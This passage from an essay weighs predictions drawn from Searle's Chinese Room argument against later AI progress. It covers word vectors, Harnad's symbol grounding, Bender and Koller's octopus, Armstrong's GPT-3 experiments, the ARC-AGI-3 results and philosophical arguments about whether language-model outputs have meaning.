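
Living neurons are further behind, and still a long way from conversation. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human and mouse neurons on an array of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. The electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss, and their rallies became longer within minutes. In 2025 the company began selling a computer that contains human neurons and can keep them alive for up to six months.

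The result also challenges the linking assumption that understanding is hard to fake. If today's language models don't understand, faking understanding was easier than building a conversational machine out of neurons. If they do understand, Searle was wrong about programs. A defender can still say that faking was hard and that the programmers won because they had far more money. This defense relies on the condition that everything else be equal.

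**Network architecture.** If software networks count as brain-like, the prediction looks much better, since neural networks beat hand-written rules. Some credit would go to the Churchlands, who argued in 1990 that networks organised like the brain were more promising than rule-following programs, but none would go to Searle. He used the brain simulator and the "Chinese gym", a gymnasium of English speakers, to argue that a simulated network understands no more than any other program. He added that a serial computer, which does one operation at a time, can compute anything a parallel network can. The man in the original room could therefore run the network alone by doing its calculations one after another.

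The Churchlands replied that a gym on the scale of a brain would need about 100 trillion people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought that such a gym, with all the connections faithfully copied, might be a large, slow and strange but working brain. So the two sides agreed that the gym was running a program but disagreed about whether it would understand. For Searle, anything that runs a program belongs to the programmers' team, including a language model on ordinary chips.

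Another problem with awarding this point is that language models fit both sides of the 2014 paper's contrast between brain-like components and "copying the functional properties of the mind". They learn by predicting text that people wrote, which is a way of copying what minds do without copying how brains do it.

**Causal powers.** The reading closest to Searle's own view is that a component is brain-like if it has the causal powers of a brain. Nobody can score the prediction on this reading, because nobody knows what those powers are, and passing a Turing test would not reveal whether a machine had them. If someone identified the powers independently, researchers could compare machines with and without them.

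### Everything else was never equal

The prediction is that brain-like components will do better "everything else being equal", a condition the actual competition did not meet. Conventional chips had received decades of investment, and the graphics processors that made large neural networks practical already had a mass market in video games. Language models also had a huge supply of text to learn from and far more engineers working on them. Nobody has given a neuromorphic or cultured-neuron project comparable resources, so the success of ordinary chips does not refute the prediction.

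More money would not make the race fair, because some of the inequality comes from the components. Engineers can copy a trained network exactly, run thousands of copies at once and go back to an earlier version when something breaks. They can't do this with a dish of neurons, which also dies. A test of whether understanding helps would have to cancel out these advantages, but they come from the materials being compared. The 2014 paper does not say which differences between the teams should count as "everything else", so people could still dispute the result of even a well-funded race.

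## Has the gap between symbols and meaning held AI back?

The 2014 paper's first prediction was that philosophical progress might help people design better AI. An idea about meaning did help, but it came from linguistics in the 1950s and fits badly with Searle's view. Later writers shared Searle's intuition but went further, expecting a system trained only on text to hit a practical limit because nothing connects its words to the world. Newer systems overcame most of the specific failures these writers named, but the expectation is hard to test in its original form because developers no longer train the leading models on text prediction alone.

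### The company words keep

The distributional hypothesis is that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, traces it to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954. For example, someone who reads that people peel pomelos, squeeze them and eat them at breakfast can guess that a pomelo is a citrus fruit without ever seeing one.

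Engineers had a statistical reason to want something like this. Early language models, called n-gram models, counted how often each sequence of words occurred. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, so almost every long sequence is new to the model. Engineers typically limited these models to the last few words, which discarded most of the context.

In 2000 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed giving every word a list of numbers, called a vector, and adjusting the numbers while a neural network learned to predict the next word. Words used in similar ways end up with similar vectors, so what the network learns from a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom carries over to one about a dog running in a room. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google trained vectors on billions of words and found that simple arithmetic captured some relations between words.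 Taking the vector for Paris, subtracting the one for France and adding the one for Italy gave a result close to the vector for Rome. Large language models also begin by turning words into vectors, but then adjust each vector to its context, so "play" has one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play".

The builders have credited both scale and ideas about meaning. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work Bengio built on, has said in lectures that he designed a small network in the 1980s to reconcile two theories of meaning. One theory held that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and the other that it is a set of features. Hinton trained the network on about a hundred facts about two family trees, such as who was whose mother. It developed internal features for generation and nationality, although neither was given to it explicitly.

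OpenAI's researchers put more weight on size. In their 2020 paper on GPT-3, they attributed the model's new abilities to scaling up to over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found that prediction errors fell smoothly as they increased model size, data and computing power, while the exact shape of the network mattered much less. Developers can act on that finding without a theory of meaning.

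But data alone was not enough. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google trained an n-gram model on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than six times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The Google model improved machine translation, but it could not answer questions or write an essay. The comparison suggests that the way a model represents words matters, but it can't show how much the vectors contributed, because GPT-3 also had a newer design and far more computing power.

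The first prediction therefore passes, even in the stricter version that requires designers to build better systems by using an idea about meaning. Searle deserves little of the credit. Harris wrote 26 years before him, and philosophers still disagree about the gap that Armstrong and colleagues hoped they would make progress on. An engineer who took Searle's argument as advice would have looked for meaning outside the symbols, but the successful approach was to study how the symbols occur together. Searle could still accept that patterns in text carry information for people who can interpret it.

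### Harnad's dictionary

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who edited the journal that published Searle's article, turned the Chinese Room into a problem for designers. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a system's symbols could mean something to the system itself, not just to the people using it. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, so that every definition leads to more unknown symbols. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, and he considered a purely symbolic AI closer to that position.

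He also drew a practical conclusion that Searle had not, that the lack of grounding "may be responsible for the limited extent" of symbolic AI's success. He proposed starting with perception. A neural network would learn which sensory features distinguish horses from other things, and the word "horse" would attach to that category. Once "stripes" was grounded in the same way, the system could learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

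This is the clearest case of someone turning Searle's gap into a design proposal. The builders of language models did the reverse, starting with words and adding images and robot bodies later. If grounding had been the main obstacle, that order should have worked badly.

In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad (2025) admits he is surprised by how well it works but still says it understands nothing. He and his colleagues have calculated that about 1,000 words are enough to define the rest of a dictionary, but a learner has to connect those first words to things through direct experience. ChatGPT has never done this, so he thinks its words are "parasitic" on the experience of the people who wrote its training text. He suggests that its performance may be explained by regularities in language that are visible only in enormous amounts of text. His position is consistent, but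 it removes most of the reason to expect ungrounded systems to perform poorly.

Harnad still makes one practical prediction. In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, he argues that putting a language model in a robot's head will not help until the robot has learned its basic categories for itself. Before that, the model would be as useless "as a bible to a baby". Google DeepMind's RT-2, a robot controller from 2023, is some evidence against this. Its developers took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on records of robot movements. It succeeded 62% of the time in situations the robot had not met before, compared with 32% for the previous controller. Harnad could answer that the images had provided some of the grounding. He also sets a much higher standard for understanding. In *Vector Grounding?*, he says a robot that learned to recognise and handle what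 its words refer to "would have a shot at it", provided its abilities came close to a person's.

### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about systems that learn from text alone. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

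*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes how closely Bender and Koller's octopus argument resembles the Chinese Room. The important difference is that the octopus is supposed to be found out, while Searle's man never is. As Guerzhoy (2024) describes the argument in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus's shallow understanding. Bender and Koller thus adopted something like the 2014 paper's linking assumption, that understanding is hard to fake, and said where the faking would fail.

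In Bender and Koller's first example, A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, and asks for advice on building it. In their second, A faces an angry bear with only some sticks and asks what to do. The octopus could get away with vague praise for the catapult, but it would have nothing useful to say about the bear. In an appendix, Bender and Koller tried the bear request on GPT-2, which gave no sensible help. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no pure language model could do the sum.

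Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic proved wrong almost immediately. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3, after seeing a few examples, correctly solved every two-digit addition problem in a test. GPT-3 had at that point been trained only to predict text, so it was the kind of system Bender and Koller had in mind. Chatbots now also give usable advice about bears and catapults.

A fair defence of the story is that the octopus had seen only two people's messages, while a language model has been trained on survival guides and engineering textbooks. But this implies that the octopus failed because it had too little text of the right kind, not because text is the wrong thing to learn from.

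Bender and Koller's main conclusion doesn't depend on these examples. They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that, under this definition, systems that deal only with words lack understanding by definition. It also objects that the octopus test shares many of the Turing test's weaknesses. Since a convincing reply about the bear would not have changed their view of what the octopus understood, it is unclear why an unconvincing one should support that view.

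### Armstrong's tricks

Armstrong returned to the Chinese Room in August 2021, when he tried to find out what GPT-3 understood. He gave it a numbered list of instructions for whoever continued the text. They had to say what kind of being they were, avoid lists, spell out all numbers, write every third sentence in another language and use at least twenty words per sentence. One instruction was to ignore two of the points. After some lines of poetry, the text broke off mid-sentence with "The problems began when I started to".

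GPT-3 finished the sentence with a reference to *Island of the Blue Dolphins*, a children's novel, then listed short facts about the book, breaking nearly every rule. Armstrong concluded that it had treated the instructions as text to continue rather than as instructions about the text. He thought most people would have understood the instructions easily.

A commenter replied that there was no right way to continue, because the instructions contradicted each other and nothing showed where they ended and the task began. Another compared GPT-3 to someone who watches a typist through one-way glass and gets an electric shock for every wrong guess about the next key. After seeing eleven numbered items, that person's safest guess is a twelfth. These objections seem right. GPT-3 had been trained to predict documents, not to obey them, so the trick showed more about its task than about its understanding.

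Armstrong also proposed a better test. Suppose that a model has to continue a diary that is mostly about the weather. It could go straight from one day's entry to the next by following patterns in the text:

T₁ → T₂

Or it could work out the weather from the entry, predict the next day's weather, and then work out what the diarist would write:

T₁ → W₁ → W₂ → T₂

Both methods usually give similar results, so the test needs a case where they differ. Armstrong's example is an entry in which the diarist promises to go away for two days, without the diary, if tomorrow is sunny. A model that predicts sunshine and understands the promise should leave the next page blank, but one that only extends the text would write another entry. Armstrong recognized a weakness in this test, which is that a model can also learn the pattern if its training text contains enough promises followed by blank pages.

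He reasoned that text patterns are easier to learn than a model of the world, and that they work in most cases. A system that does well with them is under little pressure to develop anything better, and its success doesn't prepare it for the cases where they fail. It might therefore beat people at most tasks and still fail at some that people find easy, so he suspected that "GPT-n might never achieve true general intelligence".

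The evidence from GPT-3 was already mixed. One commenter mentioned its score of 70% on WinoGrande, a test of sentences whose pronouns are hard to resolve without common sense. Guessing gives 50%, and people score 94%. The commenter also said GPT-3 had learned something about multiplication beyond surface patterns, and Armstrong agreed this was a good example.

In a follow-up, he gave GPT-3 a repetitive text about a woman's working week, with a reminder before every line that she had died on Friday. GPT-3 assigned a probability of over 99.7% to her going to work on Saturday. When he mentioned her death only once, that probability fell to about 43%, and the probability of "she was found dead" rose to 34%. He now credited GPT-3 with some understanding of words, though not much. He was treating understanding as a matter of degree that experiments can measure, whereas Searle held that a program's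 understanding is zero.

### A test that people find easy

ARC-AGI-3 is close to what Armstrong's forecast calls for. It puts the player in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all the environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. These results appeared to support Armstrong's forecast at the time.

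By November the gap had mostly closed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz reported a score of 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). One can discount the perfect score because it used an adapted setup, but the rise from under 1% to over 70% did not depend on one. Models may still fail at other things people find easy, but this benchmark no longer shows a lasting barrier.

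The result less clearly refutes what Armstrong said about GPT-n, despite the name of OpenAI's model. By GPT-n he meant systems that learn by predicting text, and developers now do much more than train models to predict text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "LLM" for models that may also handle images, computer code and commands to other software. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a correct answer or a finished task. Rewarding a model for winning an unfamiliar game encourages it to learn how the game works.

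Armstrong had allowed for this in another post on symbol grounding, where he listed reinforcement learning and human ranking of outputs among the pressures that could push a model beyond text patterns. But he thought they were very unlikely to succeed, and he expected GPT-n to level off near the best human ability. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. His forecast about what developers would achieve therefore looks wrong, though his explanation of why text prediction might fall short may still be right.

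In that post, he also suggested training a model on all the physics papers up to 1904 to see whether it could derive special and general relativity. He said he would be "extremely surprised, and mildly terrified" if it did. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present a model that could be used for the general relativity half of this test. Its training text stops before 1913, after Einstein published special relativity but before he published general relativity. They built it to study historical language and knowledge, and it has only 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on only 54 billion tokens. If it could not derive general relativity, that would be weak evidence about what a model the size of GPT-6.2 Astra could do with the same sources.

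### Knowing that it is a program

The 2014 paper left out an expectation Searle stated himself. He wrote that as soon as we knew a formal program was behind a humanlike robot's behaviour, "we would abandon the assumption of intentionality".

There was some evidence against this before Searle wrote it. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, recalled in 1976 that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Wanting privacy doesn't prove that she thought it understood her. More direct evidence comes from a study Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024. They surveyed Americans about ChatGPT, which is openly a computer program, and most thought there was at least some possibility that it had conscious experiences. People who used it more often tended to attribute more to it.

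Searle could reply that people can allow for a possibility without believing in it. His condition was also stricter than knowing that a program is involved, because he imagined that we could explain everything the robot did by pointing to the man inside and his rules. Nobody can yet explain a language model's answers in that much detail, and even Harnad, who is sure that ChatGPT doesn't understand, says we don't know how it does what it does. Searle may also have meant that we *should* abandon the assumption, a claim that a survey can't refute. But his claim looks wrong as a prediction of how people would react to learning that they were talking to a program.

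### Do the outputs mean anything?

Philosophers still defend views close to Searle's. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions. In their example, Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. She means the animal, but the object is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else sees this and naturally takes her to mean the equipment. What she said still seems false, so her intention must help determine what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could have had a different meaning. Since they think language models lack the necessary intentions, they conclude that the models' outputs are strictly meaningless.

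One reply is that a model can borrow its meanings from the people whose language it uses. Most of us can refer to Aristotle, though we never met him, because we use the name as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing doesn't determine whether a model's "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. When a person repeats an overheard remark about a bat, the original speaker's intention determines which is meant, but a model's sentence may have no original speaker.

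Hattiangadi and Schoubye's answer is strongest for single sentences. In a long reply about cricket equipment, a model will use "bat" in one sense throughout and can explain which one if asked. Someone who thinks an intention is whatever produces such consistent behaviour will say the model has one. They would deny that, so the dispute is about what intentions are, and better performance is unlikely to settle it.

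Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, takes the opposite view and argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. He points out that we say a forklift lifts things, although only people and animals once did. He also worries that people who believe AI can't really think conclude that it will never discover anything new. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't draw that conclusion. They accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs, so their argument gives no reason to expect the models to stop improving.
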